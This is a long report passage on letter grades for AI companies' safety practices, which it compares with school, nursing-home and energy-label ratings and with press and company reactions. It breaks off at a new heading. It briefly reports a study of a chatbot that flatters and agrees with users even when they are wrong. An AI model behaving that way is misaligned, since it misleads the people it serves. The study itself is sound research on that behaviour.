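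Even people who set education policy may disagree about what the middle letters mean. The Center for Assessment's *Accountability Systems Must Offer More Than School Grades* describes an exercise in which members of a state board of education wrote short descriptions of schools at each grade. Many described an A school in similar terms, but they had very little shared understanding of a B or a C. This is only an anecdote, but it matters for AI because no company has an A, so every grade policymakers see comes from the part of the scale where the board members disagreed.

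Readers also differ in how much they rely on a simple grade. Andor, Frondel and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Reflection and the Valuation of Energy Efficiency*, had about 3,600 heads of German households choose between electrical appliances. They also tested whether participants stop to check an answer that seems obvious, a habit called cognitive reflection. People with low scores responded more strongly to the letter-like efficiency classes than to detailed information. A letter grade may therefore influence a casual newspaper reader more than a procurement officer who has time to study the indicators.

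Format can influence experts too, though. The managers had worked for 25 years on average, yet a low rank changed their ratings considerably. Unlike the citizens in Olsen's experiment, they showed no clear reaction to the comparison with the past. A regulator might similarly pay more attention to a company's rank than to its progress.

Journalists are harder to study with these methods because they decide what other people see. A survey gives each participant a fixed set of facts, but a reporter can put the rank in the headline and mention the grade much later, or omit it. An experiment on journalists would have to give them a rater's full report and record what they wrote.

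A grade can change what people think of a company without changing what they do. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to the same chatbot, which tended to flatter and agree with them. One group saw no label. The others saw a banner saying that the chatbot was an AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that this behaviour had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The warnings changed how people perceived the chatbot, but not how much it influenced them.

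Other evidence on labels is mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites some research in which AI certification labels had no effect and other research in which seals on shopping websites increased trust. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people who work with AI said that labels modelled on the European energy label would help them make decisions. But people are poor judges of which formats help them, as shown by the parents who preferred the less accurate displays. A rater that wants to know whether its grades affect purchases or job applications would have to measure those choices directly.

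## What happened in other sectors that publish grades

Public officials have graded schools, nursing homes and household appliances for years, using fixed standards, a curve or a mixture of the two. Unlike the grades in the experiments on readers, these had real consequences, and the systems ran long enough for the people being graded to learn the rules.

### New York's inflated A's

New York City began giving its public schools grades from A to F in 2007. For elementary and middle schools, 85 percent of the score came from pupils' results in state maths and English tests, with most of that based on progress since the previous year. The rest came from attendance and surveys. The city could remove the principal or close the school because of a bad grade. Rockoff and Turner (2010) report in *Short Run Impacts of Accountability on School Quality* that in the first year the city decided to close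 7 of the 42 schools with an F and 2 of the 87 with a D.

New York City's Independent Budget Office (2012) explains in *Making the Grade?* that the city first used percentiles to set the cut scores for turning points into letter grades, then used fixed scores for two years, and returned to percentiles for elementary and middle schools in 2010.

| Year | Cut scores | Elementary and middle schools with an A |
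|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Percentiles | 23% |
| 2008 | Fixed | 38% |
| 2009 | Fixed | 84% |
| 2010 | Percentiles, with a limit on how far a school could fall | 25% |

By 2009, 97 percent of schools had an A or a B, and only seven schools had a D or an F. Robelen (2009) reported in *New York Test Scores Raise Eyebrows* that critics thought the grades reflected flaws in the tests and the grading more than the schools themselves.

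Fixed cut scores were only part of the cause of the inflation. The city also credited a school for each pupil whose proficiency rating in the state test stayed the same or rose. When results rose across the state, more pupils met that requirement, and grades rose sharply. If a test becomes easier, a school can earn more points without teaching its pupils more. The city also compared each school with up to 40 similar schools. A rise shared by every school should have cancelled out in that comparison, so the ranges the city used for it apparently lagged behind the results.

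New York's experience is therefore evidence against using a fixed cut score with a measure that drifts, not against absolute standards in general. The grades from a panel of AI experts can drift too, if its members slowly get used to weak practices and start giving a C to ones that once earned a D.

### What the curve fixed and what it hid

The city announced the 2010 curve that January, knowing that the state planned to make its tests harder to pass. Chalkbeat's *City to release progress reports with new formula, lower grades* (2010) called it the city's first curve, although the city had used percentiles in 2007. Scores then fell further than officials had expected, so they decided that a school with an A in 2009 could not fall below a C, and one with a B could not fall below a D.

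About 70 percent of schools dropped at least one letter grade and only 22 schools rose, according to Chalkbeat's *Most schools' grades drop as city releases report cards* (2010). A parent whose school went from an A to a C could not tell from the grade whether the school had got worse, the test had got harder or the city had given out fewer A's.

The safety net made the grades even harder to interpret. Ross Global Academy, a charter school, got an F in all three graded categories and the lowest overall score of 1,140 schools. It still got a C overall because it had received an A the year before. Of the fifteen schools with the lowest scores, eleven got a C and only two got an F. The city had combined a curve with a comparison to each school's own past, so a C no longer had a clear meaning.

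Grades can inflate even when they are set on a curve. In 2007, the city set the cut score for an A at the 85th percentile, which should have given an A to 15 percent of schools. It then added bonus points for progress among groups such as pupils still learning English. These points raised the grades of 161 of the 985 schools that Rockoff and Turner studied, and 23 percent ended up with an A.

The city made a more successful change in 2010, when it began measuring progress by comparing each pupil with pupils across the city who had got the same result a year earlier. A school gains nothing on this measure if the test becomes easier for everyone. Progress scores also became more stable. The correlation between elementary schools' scores in one year and the next was −0.02 at the start, so a good score did not predict the following year's, but it had risen to 0.33 by 2011.

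Relative measurement therefore corrected two faults, but the city could no longer see whether its pupils as a whole were learning more. Grades could also be stable without it. High schools still had fixed cut scores in 2010, and the year-to-year correlation of their overall scores stayed at about 0.8. Their points came from graduation, course credits and state exams, which evidently varied less by chance.

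Neither method made the letters reliable at the boundary between D and C, where they mattered most. A school with a D could be closed, while a school with a C was safe unless it got three in a row. The Budget Office recalculated the 2011 grades using a different but equally defensible way of comparing similar schools, and changed nothing else. Among elementary schools, 88 percent of those with an A kept it, but only 63 percent of those with a D kept theirs, and 27 percent of the D schools moved up to a C.

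The repeated changes also made the grades hard to follow over time. Of 1,137 schools the city graded in all five years to 2011, 53 percent received at least three different letter grades. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Department of Education's Controls over High School Progress Reports* (2011) recommended that the city show how each significant change in method would have altered earlier results.

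### Raising a fixed standard by a published rule

Florida has graded its schools from A to F since 1999, and its first absolute standard made an F easy to avoid. A school got one only if it failed all of reading, writing and maths. The number of F's fell from 70 in the first year to 4 in the second and none in the third. Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues (2007), in *Feeling the Florida Heat?*, attribute this partly to schools learning how the system worked. Other researchers had found that failing schools improved most in writing, which many people considered the easiest subject to improve quickly. When the state introduced a new formula in 2002, 60 schools got an F.

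Florida now raises its cut scores automatically. If at least 75 percent of schools of one type earn an A or a B, the minimum for every letter rises the following year to the next multiple of five. In *Grading Florida Public Schools*, the Florida Department of Education applied both the old and the new cut scores to the same 2026 results:

| School type | Points needed for a B, old → new | A or B on the old scale | A or B on the new scale |
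|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary | 54% → 55% | 76% | 73% |
| Middle | 57% → 60% | 79% | 67% |
| High | 60% → 65% | 76% | 50% |
| Combination | 60% → 65% | 75% | 57% |

(Combination schools teach pupils from more than one of the other levels.) This table does what New York's auditors had asked for. If half of Florida's high schools get an A or a B next year, down from 76 percent, readers will know that the new scale alone explains the fall.

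The rule raises the cut score for a B by five points for high schools but only one for elementary schools, because 60 was already a multiple of five and 54 was one short of the next. The difference isn't based on what pupils need to know. The 75 percent trigger is also relative, since it depends on how many schools do well. But the rule has a considerable advantage over New York's curve, because a school can find out next year's cut scores in advance, and another school's improvement can't lower its grade in the meantime.

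The trigger would be useless for AI companies now, because none of them has a B. Their raters need a rule for when to raise the standard as the technology becomes more dangerous, even if every company is still failing the old one.

### Nursing homes that get both kinds of grade

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the American agency that runs Medicare, has rated nursing homes from one to five stars since 2008. It gives each home separate stars for inspections, staffing and quality measures, such as how many residents receive antipsychotic drugs, and an overall rating. CMS grades inspections on a curve but uses fixed cut scores for staffing and quality measures, so each home receives both relative and absolute grades.

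Inspectors give a home points for each fault they find, so a low score is good. CMS ranks the homes within each state. The best 10 percent get five stars, the worst 20 percent get one, and the rest are divided equally among two, three and four. CMS recalculates the cut scores every month to keep these shares roughly constant. The August 2026 edition, CMS's *Nursing Home Compare Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), shows how much the same score is worth in different states:

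| State | Stars for an inspection score of 50 |
|---|---|
| Alabama | 1 |
| Florida | 2 |
| Kansas | 3 |
| California | 4 |
| New Mexico | 5 |

CMS grades homes within each state because states differ in how they inspect. The curve corrects for New Mexico's inspectors if they are simply stricter, but it hides the problem if the state's homes are worse. Residents can't tell from the stars which explanation is right. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) assigns 50 points to a single isolated fault that puts residents in immediate jeopardy. A home with one such fault in every inspection period would score 50, because the weights for the periods add up to one. Under the August cut scores, it could still have five stars in New Mexico.

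A family in El Paso, Texas, might also consider homes across the state line in New Mexico. A Texas home with a score of 30 gets four stars, and a New Mexico home with a score of 50 gets five. If inspectors in both states are equally strict, the New Mexico home is worse despite its extra star.

For the quality measures, CMS found a compromise between a fixed standard and a curve. Every so often it works out how much the average home has improved and raises the cut scores by half that amount. Suppose the average home gains 20 points. The cut scores rise by 10, so a home that stood still is 10 points worse off, and a home that improved by the average is 10 points better off. In general,

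change in a home's margin = its own improvement − ½ × the average improvement.

With a permanently fixed standard, the second term would be zero. If the cut scores rose by the whole average improvement, a home would have to improve by the average just to keep its place. The compromise gives homes some credit for progress they all share, but the top grade fills up more slowly than it would under a fixed standard.

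CMS announced this policy in 2019. LeadingAge (2026), which represents providers of care for older people, says earlier changes were irregular and often larger. CMS raised the cut scores again in July 2026. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh* (2026) warned nursing homes that some would need to perform better to keep the same star ratings.

The rule works well when performance improves but offers little guidance when it declines. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the average score of the eight AI companies in both editions of the Future of Life Institute's index fell by 0.17 points. A rater that applied the rule in both directions would have lowered its cut scores by 0.085, offsetting half of the decline. A rater can avoid this by raising cut scores after improvement and never lowering them.

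### Whether the worst performers improved

The best evidence on the effects of low grades comes from comparing schools just above and just below a cutoff score. Two schools with almost the same points can get different letter grades, and if their later results differ, the grade is a plausible cause.

Rockoff and Turner used this method on 985 New York schools. Principals learned their first grades in late September 2007, and pupils took their next tests only four to six months later, in January and March. Schools with an F improved by 2.1 points more in maths and 1.8 more in English than similar schools that got a D. Schools with a D improved by 2.1 points more in maths than similar schools that got a C. These changes are small for an individual pupil, about a twentieth of a standard deviation, but they equalled nearly a fifth of the existing gap between F and C schools.

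A simple comparison of the two years would have exaggerated the effect of the grades. The gap in maths between A schools and F schools shrank from 23.8 points to 19.1, but partly because a school that has an unusually bad year tends to do better the next year, whatever grade it gets. If xAI's score recovers in the next AI Safety Index, some of the recovery may have the same explanation.

Two studies of the New York policy support the claim that an F led to some improvement, but they don't allow a confident estimate of how much or in which subject. Rockoff and Turner found a larger effect in maths than in English. Winters and Cowen (2012), in *Grading New York*, used a similar method and found that an F improved English results in the first year, but found no statistically significant effect in maths.

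New York City stopped publishing overall letter grades for schools in 2014. *Grading Schools Promotes Accountability and Improvement* (Winters 2016), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, reports that an F still had a positive effect in 2013, though a smaller one than in 2007. Schools that would have received an F in 2014 did not improve relative to the others. This suggests that publishing the letter mattered and that collecting the scores alone did not have the same effect. But a new mayor had relaxed other parts of the system at the same time, which may explain some of the difference.

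Rouse and colleagues studied another natural experiment, Florida's 2002 change to its school grading formula. The state announced the change in March, while pupils were already taking the tests, so schools could not prepare for it. In elementary schools that got an F, results rose over the following year by 6 to 14 percent of a standard deviation in maths and 6 to 10 percent in reading. The gains were still present three years later.

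Florida's gains were larger than New York's, but that doesn't show that fixed cut scores work better than percentiles. Florida's schools had longer to respond and got help, such as priority for reading coaches. They also faced a stronger threat, because a second F within four years would let their pupils leave for private schools at public expense. Both systems published F grades with serious consequences, and low-graded schools improved under both.

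FutureEd's *How Does School Accountability Affect Teachers?* describes research by Rebecca Dizon-Ross, which found that New York schools with poor grades had less teacher turnover and better teachers afterwards. AI companies worry that low grades would drive researchers away, but the comparison with schools is loose because a teacher can help to turn a school around within a year, while a safety researcher may have no say in whether the company releases a model.

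Corporate environmental ratings are a closer parallel, because the rater cannot close a company. In *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel studied several hundred firms, some of which an independent agency rated for the first time when it widened its coverage. The newly rated firms that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than comparable firms. The response was stronger where improvement was cheap or the firm had more to gain. AI companies may similarly fix cheap faults, such as a missing policy document, and leave expensive safeguards for later.

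These studies show that organisations often respond to a bad grade, and they are evidence against the idea that failing grades always discourage organisations. None of them compares grading on a curve with grading against a fixed standard in otherwise identical conditions, so a rater can't use them to determine which produces more improvement.

### Real improvement and gaming

Higher test scores do not prove that a school teaches better. Rouse and colleagues cite earlier research which found that schools reclassified weak pupils as disabled so that their results wouldn't count, and timed suspensions to suit the testing cycle. Some Virginia schools seem to have changed their lunch menus on test days. Teachers under more pressure were more likely to cheat.

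Rouse and colleagues surveyed the principals of Florida's public schools before and after the new grades were introduced. Schools that received an F spent more time on instruction, concentrated on weak pupils and gave teachers more resources. These and other changes in policy explained more than 15 percent of the gains in reading and more than 38 percent in maths. The published version of the study, *Feeling the Florida Heat?* (2013), also concludes that real changes in teaching explain part of the gains. The rest may come from changes that the survey missed or from better preparation for the test.

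In New York, Rockoff and Turner found no sign that low-graded schools kept weak pupils away from the tests. Parents also rated these schools more highly afterwards. But pupils reported less group work and fewer hands-on activities, so teachers may have focused more narrowly on exam material. Whether that is gaming depends on how well the exams cover what a child should learn.

Nursing homes had an easier way to improve their grades, because they supply much of the data themselves. Residents with schizophrenia don't count in the measure of antipsychotic drug use, so a home that wrongly records the diagnosis can appear to give these drugs to fewer residents. In January 2023, CMS began auditing the diagnoses. If a home's records are inaccurate, its quality measures rating drops to one star for six months, and its overall rating falls by a star.

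A nursing home that reports false data can get a star it doesn't deserve under either a fixed standard or a curve. Other homes keep their stars under a fixed standard, but on a curve the false data also pushes an honest home down. Under the compromise for quality measures, false improvement raises the average, and the cut scores that honest homes must meet rise by half of that increase.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report shows that a rater's own staff can be the weak point. It graded countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and published both a rank and an absolute "distance to frontier" score, which measured each country against the best performance on record. That benchmark worked much like a ceiling that is set by peers and can't fall. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) argues that governments changed their regulations, and sometimes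 reorganised their bureaucracies, because they were ranked. India ran a campaign across several ministries to climb the list.

The World Bank ended its Doing Business report in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data behind two editions. Publishing a more absolute score alongside the ranking had not protected the report, because both were calculated from the same data. Governments that cared more about their rank had more reason to press for a better one. A rater that takes money from AI companies or needs their cooperation could face similar pressure, so it should publish the evidence for each score and let outsiders recalculate the result.

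### Making the level visible

As appliances became more efficient, the European Union added A+, A++ and A+++ above the original A on its energy label. The advantage of adding grades at the top is that a fridge keeps its grade for as long as it performs the same, but shoppers could easily mistake a plain A for the best grade available.

In 2021 the EU returned to a plain A to G scale for fridges, washing machines and several other products. It set the requirements for an A so high that it expected no model to meet them at first, which left manufacturers room to improve. Like SaferAI's scale, this one is absolute and has a deliberately demanding top grade. An empty class A matters little for fridges, since shoppers need only the best one on sale. But if an A meant that an AI company was safe enough, an empty class A would mean that no company was. Raters should therefore explain whether their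 top grade marks sufficient safety or just leaves room for improvement.

The Climate Change Performance Index leaves the first three places in its ranking vacant because no country does enough to prevent dangerous climate change, so the leader comes fourth. If the Future of Life Institute did the same, Anthropic would be fourth, Mistral would be twelfth, and no company could advertise a first place. However, a reader who sees only "fourth" will naturally assume that three others did better. The number of empty places also doesn't reflect how far the leader falls short.

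Nursing-home stars have the opposite problem. People expect stars to describe a level of quality, as they do for hotels, but CMS says in its *Five-Star Quality Rating System* that homes with five stars are "considered to have much above average quality". This relative rating doesn't show whether the average is acceptable, and for inspections, homes are compared only with others in their own state.

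The simplest remedy is to make raters disclose whether a grade is absolute or relative. EU Regulation 2024/3005 requires this for ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance performance. Raters of AI companies could do the same in one line under each grade, such as "measured against a written standard; does not depend on other companies' results".

### How far these cases apply to AI

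The most obvious difference is that there are so few AI companies. CMS doesn't calculate a separate curve for a state or territory with fewer than five homes, and uses the national distribution instead. There is no larger group of AI companies whose distribution could be used instead. Puerto Rico has nine homes, as many as there are companies in the AI Safety Index, and its curve is crude. A home there gets three stars with any score between 52 and 208, so a home with nearly four times the faults of another can have the same rating. In Texas, which has 1,171 homes, three stars covers only scores from 52 to about 88.

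The small number of AI companies limits the evidence about the effects of grading, as well as the grades themselves. Rockoff and Turner needed hundreds of schools to separate the effect of a letter grade from chance. With nine companies, a rater would learn little from comparing the average results of those just above and just below a cut score. It would do better to track particular practices. If it criticises a company for having no outside audit and the company then commissions one, the rater can look at the timing, ask the staff involved about the decision and check whether companies that weren't criticised did the same.

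The raters of AI companies also can't inspect the companies. A team of health professionals inspects each nursing home unannounced over several days, and federal staff check a sample of the inspections. The institute's panel reads what AI companies choose to publish or say in a survey. Nursing homes still distorted the part of their rating that relied on their own records, so raters who rely on companies' accounts for almost everything should expect at least as much distortion.

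CMS offers a useful way to treat missing evidence. Its 2023 guide says that a nursing home with too few inspections to judge, through no fault of its own, gets no rating and appears as "Not Available". But it also announced that, from April 2024, homes that failed to submit required staffing data, or submitted wrong data, would get the lowest possible score for staff turnover. An AI rater could likewise print "not enough evidence" for a company that no one has examined, and reserve an F for one that refuses a reasonable request or has plainly bad practices. It would need to set a deadline for the evidence, because otherwise companies would prefer to stay unrated.

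Risks also change faster in AI than in the other sectors. A ten-year-old needs about the same arithmetic this year as last year, so Florida can keep the same standard until most schools have met it. A new AI model may be able to do something dangerous that no model could do six months earlier, and a rule based on average improvement would not raise the cut scores in response.

A rater could publish a rule for raising its standard, as Florida does, but with a different trigger. For example, it could announce that once any company's model gives beginners substantial help with making a biological weapon, a B will require an outside test of the safeguards against that use. Companies would know the requirement in advance, and the standard would rise because of the danger, whether or not any company had met the old one.

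## How the press, policymakers and companies have used the grades

Most people who hear about an AI safety grade do so through a news story, and the reporter chooses whether to lead with the grade, the company's rank or a change since the last edition.

### Headlines on the July 2026 index

A search for the July 2026 index by name finds five news stories from established outlets, excluding aggregators and counting copies of the same agency story once. Digital Journal carried AFP's story, and eWeek and Axios wrote their own. The NPR programme Here & Now covered the index in Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East published the fifth, *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, and added in the headline that no firm earned above a C+.

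| Story | Headline | Opening or summary line |
|---|---|---|
| AFP, in Digital Journal | Absolute: the industry "falls short" | Relative, then absolute |
| eWeek | Absolute: no major lab "tops C+" | Absolute |
| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Relative, then absolute | Relative |
| Axios | Change over time: companies "retreat" | Change over time |
| Iowa Public Radio | Change over time: companies "weaken" commitments | Change over time |

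Of the five headlines, two give an absolute judgment, two report change over time, and one combines the rank with the absolute level. None gives the rank alone. These headlines show the range of coverage but are too few to show how common each kind was. They may be a small part of the July coverage, since the Future of Life Institute names eleven outlets that covered its December 2025 edition, including Reuters and The New Yorker.

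The institute's key findings for July 2026 open with the ranking, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind staying "on top", followed by Meta's rise and xAI's fall. Reporters mostly didn't copy this order, and it is a little surprising that nobody led with the rank alone.

The two headlines about change, from Axios and NPR, are based on the reviewers' finding that four companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Two of those companies got better grades for their safety frameworks in the same edition. Both outlets took their main news from the panel's comments rather than the grades, so a different grading scheme would probably not have changed their headlines.

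Translation made AFP's headline slightly stronger. Paraguay's La Nación ran the story as *Empresas de IA no cumplen con estándares de seguridad, advierte informe* (2026), and Brazil's Estado de Minas ran it as *Indústria global de IA não atende padrões de segurança, alerta relatório* (2026). Both headlines mean that AI companies do not meet safety standards. This suggests that the companies missed a known pass mark, but the institute has never set one for its overall grade.

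Ranks are also easy to get wrong. An article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported DeepSeek's F but then swapped its rank with Z.ai's, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

### Coverage of the December 2025 edition

The Independent's relative headline, *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study*, was about the company ranked last instead of the one ranked first. Alibaba Cloud was last, 0.04 points behind DeepSeek. But the index doesn't measure which AI does the most harm, since Current Harms is only one of its six domains. The line below the headline gave an absolute result, that none of the eight companies had scored well on existential risk.

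The same article included a threshold for adequate safety, which the index lacks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the institute's panel, wanted proof that companies could cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he compared with the requirements for nuclear reactors. This is only one reviewer's number, but it shows what he considers good enough much more clearly than a C+ does.

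*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), a Tech Brew article that Fortune republished, named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI in its headline for earning some of the worst possible grades. All three had an F for Existential Safety, an absolute grade, but so did Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which the headline left out.

One outlet appears to have reported grades from the wrong edition of the index. Jain (2025) wrote for the investors' site Stocktwits on 3 December that Anthropic and OpenAI led the latest index. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI lead new AI safety index* carried the same story, with a C for OpenAI, a C- for Google DeepMind and Fs for two Chinese companies. Those were the July 2025 grades. In December, OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and both Chinese companies a D. The ranking at the top was the same in both editions, so a reader who checked only which companies led would not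 have noticed the mistake.

### SaferAI's words and percentages

SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, gave companies both scores and labels. In *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Chow (2024) reported for TIME that Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, with 2.2 out of 5, which SaferAI called "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak", and Meta, Mistral and xAI "very weak".

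SaferAI rates companies with words instead of letters, but TIME still used both absolute levels and relative rankings in its coverage. It put SaferAI's harshest label in the headline. The version of the headline for search engines omits the word "Some", although only three of the six companies had that label. The article then opened with a relative finding and called xAI the "worst offender".

TIME also had to correct its article, which first reported that SaferAI had red teamed the models (deliberately searched them for flaws). SaferAI had assessed the companies' procedures for red teaming, which is much weaker evidence about the models.

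By July 2025, SaferAI was publishing its ratings as percentages. The headline of Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) again judged companies against an absolute standard. The article reported that Meta had overtaken Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as much as Meta in 2024. It described the 2024 and 2025 ratings as the same analysis, although SaferAI had narrowed its evidence to the companies' safety frameworks. Google DeepMind objected, fairly, that the new rating left out some of its safety work, and this omission may explain part of the company's fall.

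Semafor added that the Future of Life Institute had reached similar conclusions on the same day. It didn't mention that the institute had used SaferAI's analysis as evidence for one of its domains, so readers would have taken the agreement as stronger confirmation than it was. Semafor also summarised the institute's grades as showing that companies did "a poor or only adequate job", though the institute thought even the leaders fell short of adequate. The journalist apparently took a C or a C+ to mean adequate, as it does in many schools.

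### Mistral's last place

The institute devoted a key finding, "European dissonance", to Mistral's result. It contrasts the European Union's leadership in regulating AI with its top AI company's last-place ranking. AFP reported the ranking in the second paragraph of its story, which the South African site eNCA carried. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East repeated the contrast with European law. Although AFP is a French agency, two searches in French found no article about the result, so there is no sign that it became a national story in France.

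The contrast is also weak evidence about European regulation. The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, so it applies to Anthropic as well as Mistral. Mistral was also the only European company in the index, so its rank was automatically Europe's rank.

Mistral replied by criticising the standard. It told AFP that the index didn't suit its way of developing AI, and told Axios that the approach penalises open-source work. Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them. The company argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine open models, whereas a few companies with closed models decide in private what is safe for everyone.

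Some of the institute's indicators, such as the one for protecting safeguards against retraining by users, do favour closed models. But the three Chinese companies in the index also release open models, and all scored higher than Mistral. A company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. These indicators may explain part of the gap between Mistral and Anthropic, but they don't explain why Mistral came last.

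Constantin (2026) reports in *'A cover for the negligence'* that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC in September that the American safety debate had been a cover for rivals' negligence and that Mistral would not slow down. The interview came twelve weeks after the index and concerned the whole debate, so there is little reason to read it as a reply to the F grade.

### Policymakers and the raters' political aims

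The evidence gathered for this report does not include hearings, bill analyses or regulators' documents, so it does not show whether policymakers who use the grades cite the level, the rank or neither.

The raters themselves use the grades to argue for regulation. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, told TIME that its ratings are a stopgap until governments do their own assessments. When the July 2025 index came out, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said it showed that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and that companies need binding standards like those for medicine, food and aircraft. He told Kulp he wanted an agency like the Food and Drug Administration that would require companies to convince experts a model is safe before selling it.

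The case for a law is that even the best company isn't good enough, which requires reading the grades against an absolute standard. If the index showed only that Anthropic did better than Mistral, a legislator could conclude that customers should simply choose Anthropic.

Using the grades to argue for a law also conflicts somewhat with the institute's other aim of starting a "race to the top". If companies improved a great deal in response to the grades, the index would be evidence that voluntary pressure works. If they didn't improve, the case for a law would be stronger, but the index would have failed as an incentive. A critic could say that the institute benefits either way, but both aims can be sincere, since the institute may want companies to improve now and still doubt that they will improve enough without a law.

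### What the companies said

Most companies have avoided arguing about their grades. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI told The Independent that it worked with independent experts to build strong safeguards and test its models, and Google described its safety framework. Neither company disputed a particular grade or promised changes in response.

Answering the institute's survey is a more concrete response. Five of eight companies did so in December 2025, and five of nine in July 2026:

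| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Answered | Answered |
| Meta | Did not answer | Answered |
| xAI | Answered | Did not answer |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Did not answer |

Tegmark told Axios that there was almost no interest at first but that more than half the companies had taken part, which "shows that they care". Participation has grown over the longer term, which supports him, but the share most recently fell from 63 to 56 percent. Answering also earns credit on one of the institute's indicators, so companies may take part as an easy way to improve their grades.

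Kulp's headline named both Meta and xAI in December. By July, Meta had started answering the survey and xAI had stopped. Meta may have been embarrassed and xAI resentful, but neither company has publicly given the grade as its reason.

There is little evidence about whether Anthropic advertises its first place. The web page that introduces Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) doesn't mention the index, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes there that building AI safely isn't "a niche concern or a competitive differentiator". The page is weak evidence, though, because a company would be more likely to use its rank in a sales pitch or in documents for investors.

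### Whether any company changed its practices

The institute tells each company how to improve its score "with relatively modest effort". Comparing the July 2025 advice with later developments gives a rough idea of what companies did.

| Company | Advice in July 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Publish its full whistleblowing policy | More openness about the policy by December 2025, according to Tegmark |
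| xAI | Strengthen its draft safety framework | A fuller framework by July 2026, graded D |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | Publish the framework it promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul | No framework by July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Publish a comprehensive framework | No framework by July 2026 |
| All companies | Publish a plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | Best grade for Existential Safety in July 2026: D+ |

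Google DeepMind's whistleblowing policy is the best candidate for a change that a grade helped to cause. The advice was specific, and the change required little effort and came within five months. But the institute had also named OpenAI as the example to match, so Google DeepMind may have been responding to a competitor. A statement from Google that the index had influenced the decision would confirm the link, but Tegmark did not cite one.

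OpenAI published its policy under pressure from journalists. It was the only company to have published its full policy by July 2025, and the institute says it did so only after media reports revealed restrictive non-disparagement clauses, which limit what people may say about the company.

Legal requirements may also explain the fuller safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute noted in July 2026 that xAI and four other companies had published or updated theirs as American and European compliance deadlines approached. xAI would probably have had to do much of this work even without the grades.

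Timing can also be misleading evidence that a rating prompted a company to act. SaferAI called Meta, xAI and Mistral "very weak" in October 2024, and Campos told Chow he hoped that xAI would publish something within six months. Meta published a framework in February 2025 and xAI had a draft by that July, but both had promised a framework in Seoul five months before SaferAI rated them. Mistral had made the same promise and received the same label, and it still had no full framework in July 2026, so neither the promise nor the bad rating was enough to make it act.

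At least one practice that the Future of Life Institute had praised disappeared. In July 2025 it credited Anthropic with the only human uplift trials, which concerned biological threats. In December it listed the absence of such a trial among the ways Anthropic had got worse, and by July 2026 no company had run one on its flagship model. Anthropic ranked first in all three editions.

Tegmark also told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. This is plausible, since employees who want stricter safeguards could use a bad grade to make their case. But the claim comes from the rater and doesn't identify a company or a decision.

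### Whether first place gives undeserved credit

People may remember that Anthropic came first and forget that it got a C+. Some coverage does separate the rank from the grade. The data-graphics site Voronoi titled its summary of the July 2025 edition *Anthropic Scores Best in AI Safety Report* and gave the grade only in the text below. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), a newsletter article on the latest edition, opens by calling Anthropic the safest AI company in the world according to independent experts, although the experts had said only that it was the best of the nine companies they graded.

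Even Tegmark, who chairs the organisation that publishes the index, made a similar slip. When Krishan asked about the American companies at the top of the table, Tegmark wondered aloud why the top three were "good at safety", though their grades were a C+ and two C's. If he can describe companies as good in conversation when they are only better than the others, the index's readers probably do too.

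But Krishan's article is also the best evidence against the worry. Krishan puts "safest" in quotation marks and sharpens the criticism by contrasting Anthropic's first-place rank with a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said he didn't know how the system had been used. Krishan also reports that the top grade was a C+. The headline's contrast depended on Anthropic ranking first, so the rank brought the company scrutiny as well as credit.

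Most news stories also reported the two results together. AFP put both in one sentence, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East put both in one headline. eWeek warned companies that buy AI against reading the index as a list of safe and unsafe vendors. It told them to ask every supplier for recent test results and explanations of weakened commitments, so a buyer who followed its advice would give Anthropic no special trust.

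Anthropic's critics mostly attribute its reputation for safety to its own branding. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. She thinks it has long given too little attention to everyday harms, such as chatbot errors. The statement that the Center for AI Safety joined in November also challenges the company's safety branding. The index may add to Anthropic's reputation, but the company had built that reputation before the first edition came out.

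The record contains a few examples of people using a company's rank to praise it, but no case of a customer, investor or recruit who trusted Anthropic more because of its rank. Such cases would be hard to find even if they were common, because people seldom explain publicly why they chose a supplier.

### Whether low grades get the rater dismissed

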